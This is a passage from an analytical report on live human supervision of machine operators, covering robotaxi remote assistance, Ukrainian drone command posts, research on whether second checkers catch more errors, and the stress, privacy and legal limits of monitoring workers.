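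Discarding alerts saves a supervisor the most work, but it also carries the most risk. If a filter removes 80 percent of the gaze detector's false alarms and 5 percent of the true ones, a supervisor can follow 12 operators instead of five with the same reserve, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining alarms will be true. But over an eight-hour shift, the filter will hide about five real lapses by those 12 operators from the supervisor.

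The supervisor could also grow complacent about the filter, so the filter should pass on a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise discard. In this example it discards about 230 a shift, so checking one in 20 would take under 25 minutes. These checks would seldom rescue anyone in time, but they would show whether the filter was discarding the wrong alerts.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the war in Ukraine, recommends limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time. A limit protects the person's attention but doesn't reduce the number of problems, so it is safe only if the machine does something harmless when nobody answers. Stopping isn't always harmless, because a stalled robotaxi may block an ambulance.

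### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. When a car sends a question, such as whether a lane is open, an available agent answers it and returns to the pool. The agents don't continuously monitor the cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines.

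A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Its members also have a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo told the senator in its letter that nobody has used the tool outside training.

The website Human Progress argues that having 70 agents for 3,000 cars shows that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does rule out people secretly driving the cars, since nobody can drive 43 at once, but it doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. If each answer took 20 seconds and the agents were busy two-thirds of the time, they could answer about 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so that would be about one request every three miles. The 70 agents could equally be mostly idle,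 with one request every 300 miles.

Tesla's letter says that its operators in Austin and Palo Alto can drive a car remotely only as a last resort. It says they can take direct control only once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and that the system then limits them to 10 mph. The letter also says that direct control starts only from a standstill.

Even at these speeds, operators have hit things. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found three crashes under remote control in Tesla's reports to the regulator, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays two more from August:

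| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

The last three caused only property damage. A safety monitor had asked for help before each of the first two, but the car still hit something. At 8 mph a car covers 3.6 metres a second, so anyone watching the remote operator would have had very little time to object.

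Electrek notes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is to be expected because crash reports cover only crashes. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control.

### Who watches the remote staff

The letters to Markey are the best public account of how companies supervise their remote staff:

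| Company | During the shift | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Policy limits phones and irrelevant talk; managers can order drug tests | Recorded sessions, linked to each user |
| May Mobility | Managers observe staff at work and remove anyone too tired | Screen recordings of shifts, reviews of single cases |
| Motional | Supervisors on site, available for oversight | Logged interactions |
| Nuro | Ongoing monitoring, without details | Logs and reviews |
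| Tesla | Software detects inattentiveness; team leads approve extra breaks | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | Supervisors give support in real time | Sampled checks, monthly coaching |
| Zoox | Supervisors monitor performance in real time | Logged inputs, audits |

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, describes the most complete supervision. Its managers assess each person before the shift, watch for fatigue during it and keep the staff's phones out of reach. It also says it employs relatively few remote staff, which makes this much easier.

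Zoox and May Mobility come closest to live supervision in the sense used here, though their letters omit how many people each supervisor follows. Waymo's agents typically deal with a car for only seconds, so a supervisor can hardly correct an answer before the car acts on it. A supervisor can still notice that an agent is tired or answering too fast and take them off the queue. Waymo says it instantly decertifies agents for mistakes and retrains them before they return, but this happens after the car has received the answer.

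Almost all of this information comes from the companies. An outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's program and spent several days at one of Waymo's centres. The audit checked that Waymo followed an industry guideline, and Waymo's summary doesn't include how often agents gave wrong answers or how often supervisors caught them.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Several called the figure confidential, and May Mobility also said that the companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead. Cummings, quoted by Futurism, thinks they withhold it because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo says that its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so its objection to publishing a raw count has some merit. But it could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did,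 which Markey asked for.

Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase capacity. Its published figures can be used to calculate a worldwide average, but that doesn't show how many people would be free in the next blackout. The United States has no federal standard for any of this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA in March 2026 to investigate the industry's remote operations. His findings cover the agents' licences, locations and connections, but include little about their supervisors.

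### Live video in Ukraine

Ukrainian command posts probably follow their operators' live video more closely than any other organisation at war. Since 2022 reporters have described rooms where officers watch drone feeds on banks of screens. Reconnaissance drone pilots stream their video over the internet, often through a satellite terminal, and battalion or brigade officers watch it while they speak or text with the pilot. Delta, the army's digital command system, combines these feeds with a shared map.

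This lets a superior see the target clearly and stop or redirect the pilot within seconds. The superior can tell little about the pilot's condition, though, because the screen doesn't show whether the pilot has slept.

The volume is also hard to handle. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, an AI system linked to Delta, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, and that people still validate the targets. If each validation took two minutes, the work would take 400 hours a week and need three people on duty around the clock. At 20 minutes each, it would need 24. The article warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" what the software proposes, and recommends treating near-total approval under heavy load as a warning sign. A supervisor could check the validators by re-examining a sample of their targets. Re-examining 2% at 20 minutes each would take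 80 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs.

The distance between operators and the front is growing. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, and that Ukraine's defence minister wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country. Operators in a few buildings far from the fighting would be much easier to supervise in person, but they would depend more on a link that the enemy is trying to cut.

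### When there is nothing to transmit

Jamming can break two links. If the enemy jams the link between the drone and its operator, the operator loses control of the drone and the supervisor can only watch someone with a blank screen. If the link between the operator and the command post fails, the operator can keep working unsupervised, much as the gunship crew did at Kunduz.

Ukrainian and Russian forces have adapted to jamming in two ways, with opposite effects on supervision. Some attack drones trail a thin optical fibre for many kilometres. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the operator and the command post can watch the video until impact. Other drones fly the last stretch by themselves. Once the operator marks a target, the software locks onto it, and the drone continues even if the operator and the command post lose the signal.

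The supervisor's last chance to correct the operator is when the operator picks the target. A command post that wants a check at that point has to do it while the link still works, for instance by having a second person confirm the lock.

Interceptor drones leave even less to supervise. According to the Cipher Brief, the designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor meant it to find and destroy attacking drones without anyone approving each strike. This is a reasonable choice for shooting down drones, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could get people killed. A supervisor can still control when and where the operator switches the system on.

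Losing the link also leaves the records incomplete. An attack drone destroys its stored data when it explodes, so a reviewer can get from it only what it sent before the link failed. The operator's control station can keep a copy of every command up to that moment, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require a link.

### The case against watching from above

Some officers and analysts say that live video tempts senior commanders to take over from their subordinates. P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, called such commanders "tactical generals" in 2009. He described a four-star general who spent two hours watching a drone's video of a compound and then chose the size of the bomb himself. People have made similar complaints about Ukrainian command posts, where a brigade commander can see a single squad and may be tempted to direct it.

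Western armies teach officers to set a goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it, partly because the people on the spot know things that a camera doesn't show. A drone's camera has a narrow field of view, and a general watching the feed can't hear the gunfire to one side. Subordinates who expect a call from above may also start waiting for it, and then they will be slow to act when the link fails.

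Micromanaging one operator also takes the supervisor's attention away from the others. A supervisor with 20 operators who spends half an hour steering one of them will miss about ten alerts from the group. A senior officer who chooses the target has become the operator, usually with no superior watching them.

Supporters of live feeds reply that the video can equally well reduce interference with operators, because a commander who can see that things are going well doesn't need to radio for a report every few minutes. At Uruzgan and Kunduz, people above the operators did too little, and better information could have given someone grounds to order a pause.

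The reply is convincing if the supervisor's powers are narrow. If a supervisor can only ask questions and delay or stop an action, the officer on the spot still has to choose the target. Supervisors would also be much less tempted to sit and watch if they opened a feed only for an alert or a random check. An army could log who opened each feed and what they ordered, to see whether senior officers were supervising operators or doing their jobs for them. Getting generals to accept these limits would be harder, since in most armies they are entitled to give direct orders.

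## Does a second watcher catch what the first one misses?

Supervisors are placed above operators on the assumption that two watchers catch more failures than one. A watcher here means anyone who looks for failures, whether an operator monitoring a machine or a supervisor monitoring the operator. High-hazard industries have long relied on two-person checks, but Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that there is little evidence to support confidence in them.

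### The arithmetic of two watchers

Suppose a watcher working alone misses 20 percent of failures. If a second watcher is equally good and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of failures, a fifth as many as one watcher would.

Now suppose each watcher relaxes because the other is there, and misses 45 percent. Together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent, which is no better than one watcher working alone.

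More generally, let *m* be the share of failures that an operator misses alone, *x* the share the operator misses once there is a supervisor, and *y* the share of those that the supervisor misses too. The supervisor helps only if

*xy* < *m*.

An operator who slips from missing 20 percent to missing 40 percent therefore needs a supervisor who catches more than half of what gets past. If both watchers relax equally, they break even when each misses the square root of *m*:

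| Missed by one person alone | Missed by each of a pair at break-even | Fall in each person's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 20% | 45% | 31% |
| 40% | 63% | 39% |
| 60% | 77% | 44% |

The better people are at catching failures alone, the less they have to relax when working in pairs before the second person adds nothing. If one person catches 95 percent of failures, only the other 5 percent are left for a partner to add.

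### Less effort when two people share the job

People often put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. The classic experiments had people clap or pull on a rope. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested the effect on a job much closer to an operator's.

Thirty-six people, nearly all students, did three tasks at once in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. In one task, an automated system made 144 decisions, and participants could verify each by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while the others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result would count.

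People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions. People with a partner checked 85, and the two partners together covered 125. If each partner had checked 112 decisions and chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137, so it achieved only about half the expected gain from adding a second person. The pair's advantage of 13 decisions over one person working alone could be due to chance in so small a sample. It also came mainly in the first eight minutes, because people working alone checked more as time went on and people with partners checked slightly less.

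The system in that study never made a mistake, so the results show how much people checked but not what they would have caught. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, used a similar task that included failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. If the partners' misses were independent, a 25 percent drop would cancel the benefit of a second person only if each could catch at least about 89 percent of failures alone, which is plausible for a simple check of two readings.

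In the 2018 study, some pairs expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. These pairs checked about as much as people working alone, and they showed a team advantage.

Too many watchers may make things worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15 percent when someone joins the crew. In his calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger ones eventually do worse.

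### Trusting the same machine

Two careful people can also make the same mistake. Suppose that each watcher misses 20 percent of failures, and that half of these never show on the screen they share. Both watchers will miss that 10 percent. They will also both miss about 1 percent more by chance, so the pair misses 11 percent of failures, instead of the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent. A third watcher would lower the figure to about 10 percent, and adding more watchers could not bring it below that.

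When a single cause disables a system and its backups together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. In July 1989 an engine on a DC-10 airliner exploded and the debris cut all three of its hydraulic systems, any one of which should have been enough to control the plane. People can fail together in the same way. In Uruzgan, the drone crew and the analysts watched the same video and agreed that they saw rifles, but nobody later found any.

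A second watcher may not help when both people trust the same automated aid. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students flew a simple simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the students knew that their gauges and map were always right.

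On average the crews missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference. Two independent watchers, each with that miss rate, would together have missed only about 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have detected a gain that large.

Shared trust in the aid is probably part of the explanation. In a separate experiment in the same report, students working alone missed an average of 2.44 of six events with the aid and only 0.18 without it. The co-pilot also had to do multiplication problems while monitoring and could not press any of the buttons, so a supervisor with no other task and the power to act might have caught more.

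A short explanation of the two kinds of error helped more than a second crew member. Students who received it in training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, had no significant effect.

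### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) used a machine as the first watcher. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

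Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. The researchers suspect that the students with a robot looked over the boards as usual but took in less of what they saw. If so, a supervisor who judges operators by gaze or review time would miss the problem, because both groups would look equally careful.

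The result is fragile because the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the robot can only make people worse. Loafing reduced what the students added, but the robot still helped overall. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students' finds brought the total to about 94, or 98 percent. People working alone found about 80 percent.

It is less clear whether people do the same with AI software that has no body. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, reviews how people could come to follow a machine's recommendations without analysing them, which it calls "algorithmic loafing". The name may be new, but the behaviour looks much like automation complacency.

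### Experiments in which pairs did better

The best evidence for a second watcher comes from the same laboratory in Berlin. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people look for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble breast X-rays. Only one image in ten contained one. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors.

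In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector saw the other's findings. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets and individuals 40 percent. Two individuals who weren't paired would together have found 65 percent, so there was no sign of loafing. In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by a colleague who was nearly perfect until the last quarter, when the colleague missed all nine targets. Pairs found 67 percent of those nine, again far more than individuals.

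Three things may explain the contrast with the control-room studies. The inspectors had only one task, so they had no other work to turn to when they relaxed. They also performed poorly, and the break-even table shows that people who find 40 percent of targets alone can each lose nearly half their effectiveness before a pair does no better than one person working alone. No two inspectors worked together, either. Cymek calculated each pair's score afterwards by combining two people's results, which makes the pair more independent than colleagues who share an office.

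Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over 320 images in the first experiment. This happens whenever either watcher can raise the alarm. Over 1,000 minutes of monitoring an operator, two independent copies of the gaze detector described earlier would catch about one more inattentive minute than a single copy, but would raise 96 false alarms instead of 49. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more lapses. The two-person check in Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires agreement, which suits its purpose because acting on a false match is the more harmful mistake there.

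Double checks by nurses did better still. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, double checks caught every case of a wrong vial, while single checks caught 54 percent. Double checks caught only 33 percent of errors in dosing by the patient's weight, but single checks caught 9 percent. Two independent checkers with the same skill would have caught about 79 percent of the wrong vials and 17 percent of the dosing errors, so these pairs gained more than independence alone would explain, perhaps because two people can talk a doubt through.

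### What happens at work

Results from ordinary workplaces are less encouraging. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, who looked at how hospital nurses gave medicines. The nurses did more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only 1 percent of the checks were independent. A nurse who asks a colleague "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" complies with the rule but gives the colleague the answer. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

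In 2012, Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes weekly safety advice for hospitals, summarised an earlier review. Only three of the reviewed studies included numbers, and they showed errors falling by about 30 percent. That would be well worth having, but it is far below the 80 percent expected if two people each missed one error in five independently. The reviewers thought the evidence was too limited to settle the question.

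In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched six databases and found nine studies from outside healthcare. Two concerned aviation, three chemical manufacturing, and four proofreading or visual search. In none did two people detect more errors than one. Second checks are a very common safety measure, but they have been tested little. Nine studies of mostly fair quality can't show that they are useless, and Cymek's later experiments suggest that they can help.

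Breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same X-ray, has given mixed results too. Cymek cites studies that found a small gain, others that found none, and one in which false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected.

### Keeping two judgements apart

Most of these experiments gave two people the same job. A supervisor's job differs from the operator's, which should help because people loaf more when their work duplicates someone else's. If the supervisor watches the operator while the operator watches the machine, neither can assume that the other has done their part. This is an inference from the general research on loafing, since the control-room experiments didn't include a supervisor.

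A second checker should reach a verdict before seeing the first checker's. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people checking chemicals after a highly reliable colleague cut their own checking sharply only when they could see that colleague's ratings. In a 1997 proofreading experiment by Conte and Jacobs, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable reader, but not after an unreliable one. Hiding the first verdict therefore matters most when the first checker is reliable. A supervisor usually can't avoid seeing what the operator did, but can still look at the scene before reading the operator's explanation.

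A second watcher needs separate information, because blinding them to the first watcher's judgment does not help when both see the same wrong thing on screen. At Kunduz, a supervisor could have learned something from the no-strike list that the gunship's camera could not show. Automated watchers need separate information too, because neural networks trained separately for the same task tend to fail on some of the same inputs. Giving them different sensors usually helps more than retraining them.

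The 2018 control-room study is the clearest evidence that individual accountability helps, since the prospect of individual feedback was enough to restore the checking. Being visible to the next person may also help. In Cymek's 2024 experiment, first inspectors whose marks went to a colleague spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So an operator who knows a supervisor will look at a particular decision may well take more care over it.

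Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly airline-type flights in a simulator, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

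If the operator and supervisor share a bonus for finishing on time, both gain from letting a doubtful case pass. The experiments provide little evidence about this, beyond showing that scoring only the team does harm. The sleeping night shifts at Peach Bottom suggest that shared incentives matter. A supervisor from another department, whose pay doesn't depend on the operator's output, is a cheap precaution.

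An organisation can measure whether these conditions hold by planting the same errors for both people and recording their answers separately. If each misses 20 percent and both miss the same 4 percent, their failures are independent. If both miss the same 15 percent, the second person is mostly repeating the first one's mistakes. Estimating this well would take a few hundred planted errors, so the test is practical only across a whole control room.

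### Who watches the supervisor?

Supervisors can fall asleep too. If an operator needs a supervisor because people are unreliable, the supervisor seems to need one as well, and so on without end.

Each person added to the chain is a weaker check than the last. Suppose an operator is inattentive for 2 percent of the minutes in a shift and the supervisor misses a tenth of those. That miss rate is fairly optimistic, since Patient Safety Solutions puts the error rate for supervisors checking someone else's work in other industries at 10 percent or more. A third person watching for the supervisor's misses would have something to notice in one minute out of 500, or less than once in an eight-hour shift on average. People miss rare things more often, so the third person's job would be harder than the operator's.

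Not every layer has to be live, however. The operator's lapse may do harm within seconds, but a supervisor who has become careless usually stays careless for days or weeks, and a slower check can find that out. There are several ways to end the chain:

- A machine can check simple things about the supervisor, such as whether they answered an alert within a minute, and pass the alert to someone else if they didn't. The alarm on a ship's bridge already does this for the officer on watch. It works only while nobody switches it off, so somebody has to test it, but a weekly test is a task that people do reliably.
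- An outside auditor can stage lapses. An operator picks up a phone on purpose, with the machine safely stopped or in a simulator, and the auditor times how long the supervisor takes to call. This would show more than an audit of procedures such as the one TÜV SÜD made of Waymo's remote staff, whose published summary has no error rates.
- The organisation can accept the risk that remains. Someone has to do this in the end, because auditors also make mistakes.

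The regress is therefore a good argument against adding layers of live watchers, but a weak argument against having a single one. Accepting a risk deliberately also differs from leaving it unexamined. When Uber removed the second operator from the passenger seat, it accepted the risk of a lone operator without adequate procedures for assessing that risk.

### Changing the machine instead

The alternative to a second watcher is to give the first one less to catch, or more time to catch it. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and its operator misses 20 percent. The figures for each change below are assumptions, chosen to show how the options compare:

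| Change | Errors the operator must catch | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second watcher, independent | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Second watcher, both relax | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Slower machine, halving the misses | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Narrower limits, halving the errors | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Automatic check that stops nine in ten | 100 | 40% | 40 |

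An independent second watcher does as well as any other measure in the table, but the result ranges from 40 to 200 depending on how the two people behave. Slower speeds and narrower limits offer a smaller potential benefit but are more dependable, because they work whether or not anyone feels responsible.

Slowing the vehicle leaves more time to intervene. At Tempe the operator would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. At 25 mph, with the same braking, she would have had about 5.5 seconds. That is enough for a cabin alarm, which took about 4.5 seconds in the earlier example to detect a glance and get the driver to brake, but not for a remote supervisor. A crash at 25 mph would also have been less likely to kill. But a slow car is a hazard on a fast road, and a company that tests at 25 mph learns little about how its software performs at 45.

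Restricting where a machine can operate and what it can do prevents some errors altogether. If a drone's software rejects any route over a crowded field, the operator doesn't have to check the map to avoid the crowd. An AI agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete the only copy, even if its user carelessly approves the deletion. But the restrictions reduce the useful work the machine can do, and users tend to ask for wider limits once it has worked well for a while. The limits also work only if whoever set them foresaw the danger.

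Automatic checks can take over part of the operator's job. Patient Safety Solutions reports a view that scanning a barcode at a hospital bedside may be more reliable than a double check. The scanner compares two codes, so expectations don't affect the result, but it can't detect that a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. In cars, Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. But a check that relies on the main system's sensors can miss what the main system misses, as the San Antonio crash showed.

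Automatic checks also make the remaining errors rarer and probably harder to spot, which is why the table uses a 40 percent miss rate for the operator. Removing the operator is reasonable where the machine can always stop safely by itself. Where it can't, a second watcher is most useful for the 100 errors that the checks leave. An independent one would reduce the number missed from 40 to 16.

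## What does live supervision cost the people supervised?

Live supervision creates a record of an operator's work that employers, insurers and prosecutors can use. Operators and their unions object that supervision makes the job more stressful, intrudes on their privacy and gives managers a way to target people they dislike. They also fear being blamed for failures that began elsewhere.

### Stress, satisfaction and performance

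Most research on monitored workers comes from laboratories and call centres. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and students, mostly American, in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They express each effect as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | All studies | Workplaces | Laboratories |
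|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and slacking | 0.09 | Not compared | Not compared |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that if an employer monitored half its staff, about 55 percent of the monitored half would feel more stress than the typical employee, compared with about 45 percent of the rest. The figure for workplace performance is too close to zero to count as a gain.

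Monitoring was more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 without it. Live supervision nearly always involves feedback, so the larger figures are probably the better guide, although they come from only some of the studies.

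The performance result applies poorly to safety-critical operators. Researchers mostly measured speed, accuracy at data entry or ratings of call-centre agents, and in one experiment students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. None of this resembles noticing a rare failure after hours of quiet. The nearest case is a 2020 study of airline captains, who burned less fuel when they had a target to meet, but people can't stay alert just by deciding to, as captains can decide to save fuel. Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals because it is a single, well-defined behaviour. Keeping a phone out of the cab is also a single, well-defined behaviour, so the excluded studies may be closer to an operator's situation than the included ones.

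The lack of any performance gain weakens the claim that people work better because someone is watching. It provides little evidence about whether intervention helps, because a supervisor who phones a drowsy operator can prevent a crash even if monitoring doesn't improve the average worker's performance. The stress finding probably applies to operators too, since they dislike scrutiny as much as anyone.

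How an employer monitors people seems to affect how they feel about it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with an increase in performance. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and linked close monitoring, including by camera, to lower job satisfaction and commitment.

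### Cameras in lorry cabs

Lorry drivers are the largest group of operators with cameras pointed at them, and most dislike it. The American Transportation Research Institute, the US trucking industry's research body, surveyed 2,100 drivers, lawyers and insurers for a 2023 report. Drivers who had these cameras gave them an average approval of about 2 out of 10.

*Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras*, Leslie's 2024 presentation of ATRI's findings, reports that drivers' approval of the cameras rises with use. Approval is also 22 percent higher for cameras that save only clips of particular events, such as hard braking, than for cameras that record continuously. J. J. Keller's *Can new ATRI research help improve low driver approval on driver-facing cameras?* reports that approval was 87 percent higher where companies used the video as a safety measure. These gains start from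 a very low base of about 2 out of 10, so even an 87 percent increase leaves approval below 4.

A survey of more than 500 professional drivers by Together for Safer Roads, a road safety coalition, looks more favourable. Automotive Fleet reports that 52 percent considered themselves safer drivers since getting an in-cab camera, and over a quarter recalled avoiding a crash because of an alert. Drivers may well dislike a camera and still think it works. But both surveys record opinions, and drivers' memories are unreliable evidence that a crash was avoided. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams*, ATRI has since begun comparing companies' safety records from before and after they installed the systems.

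### Cameras in locomotives

The Federal Railroad Administration's 2023 rule, *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains*, requires US passenger railways to have cameras facing both the track and the crew in the cab in the lead locomotive of every passenger train by October 12, 2027. The cameras must record whenever the train is moving, and the system must keep at least the last 12 hours of footage.

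The rule requires recording but not live viewing. Passenger railways opposed live monitoring because of the staff it would need, and the agency dropped wording that they thought implied it. The agency doesn't object to railways choosing to watch live, though. A commuter railway near San Diego can already see into its cabs whenever a train is within range of the wireless network along the track, and the agency noted that this could allow the railway to intervene.

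Crews' main protection is a limit on whom managers may check. Railways that use cab recordings to test whether employees follow the rules must choose the employees at random and finish within 72 hours of the end of the shift. The agency says that constant surveillance of one employee would violate the randomness requirement. These limits stop a manager from searching weeks of video of a union representative. But random selection is a poor fit for live supervision, because a good supervisor spends the most time watching the engineer who sounds tired on the radio. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, calls for "objective, neutral criteria", and a fatigue alarm with the same threshold for everyone would be objective and neutral but not random. The agency would have to say whether checking on a tired engineer counts as a test.

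Rail unions disagreed about the rule. SMART and a federation of transport unions welcomed random selection. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen accepted it as an improvement but opposed any use of the recordings for tests, warning that crews would put performing for the camera ahead of responding to events. The agency replied that railways had used cab cameras for years without any observable effect on safety. It also reviewed the research and could not determine how effective the cameras are. It expects them to cost railways $42 million to $87 million over ten years, and expects the benefit to come mainly from crews knowing that a supervisor might be watching.

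The unions also wanted the cab cameras off when trains stand still. Crews can wait at a signal for hours, and the engineers' union said that cameras might record people changing their clothes or expressing breast milk. The agency let railways keep recording everywhere but the toilet compartment, partly to catch intruders and help with investigations. It cited a 1989 Supreme Court decision to argue that crews have no expectation of privacy in a cab, but in the passage it quotes, the Court called railway workers' expectations only "diminished". On live supervision, the unions have the better argument, because a supervisor has little to correct in a parked train.

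Crews sometimes misuse the privacy they have. The agency viewed a recording of a freight engineer who had covered the cameras in his cab but missed one near the back wall. It showed him apparently playing a game on a personal device while the train was moving. Under the eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices*, anyone who deliberately disables a camera on a passenger locomotive risks a fine and disqualification from safety-sensitive work.

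Freight railways are exempt from the rule. The largest ones told the agency that they would soon have about 20,500 cameras facing their crews, which leaves many freight crews on camera without the rule's protections. In the NTSB's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023), Jennifer Homendy objected to the exemption for a different reason, calling the agency's doubts about the cost "an affront" to communities that have lived through a freight disaster.

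### Inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act limits what employers can use AI to infer about operators. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

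A fatigue detector doesn't need the exception, because the Act's preamble treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. Its example is a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission read the safety exception as covering life and health but not property, and said it doesn't allow general monitoring of stress levels at work.

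Attention falls somewhere between the two. Under the guidelines, a school may use software to track where a student's eyes point during an online exam, but not to infer students' interest and attention from their expressions. By analogy, a camera system that records "eyes off the screen for ten seconds" is less likely to be prohibited than one that records "disengaged", even if both use the same images.

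### Privacy and biometric law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the rest of the monitoring. An employer must have a legal basis for it, tell staff about it, collect no more data than the purpose requires and assess the risks first. Consent is seldom a valid basis, because employees can't freely refuse their boss.

Continuous filming is hard to justify under these rules. In December 2024 the French data-protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for filming its staff constantly, with sound, and for using software that logged pauses in typing and mouse movement and took regular screenshots. A company that runs a dangerous process has a much better reason to film its control room. But logging pauses would be especially unfair to operators, because someone monitoring a machine properly may not touch the keyboard for an hour.

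The United States has no general equivalent, but some states protect biometric data. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must give notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF, a freight railway, had recklessly violated the law 45,600 times by collecting lorry drivers' fingerprints at its gates. The damages came to $228 million, but the judge threw out the award, and BNSF later settled for $75 million.

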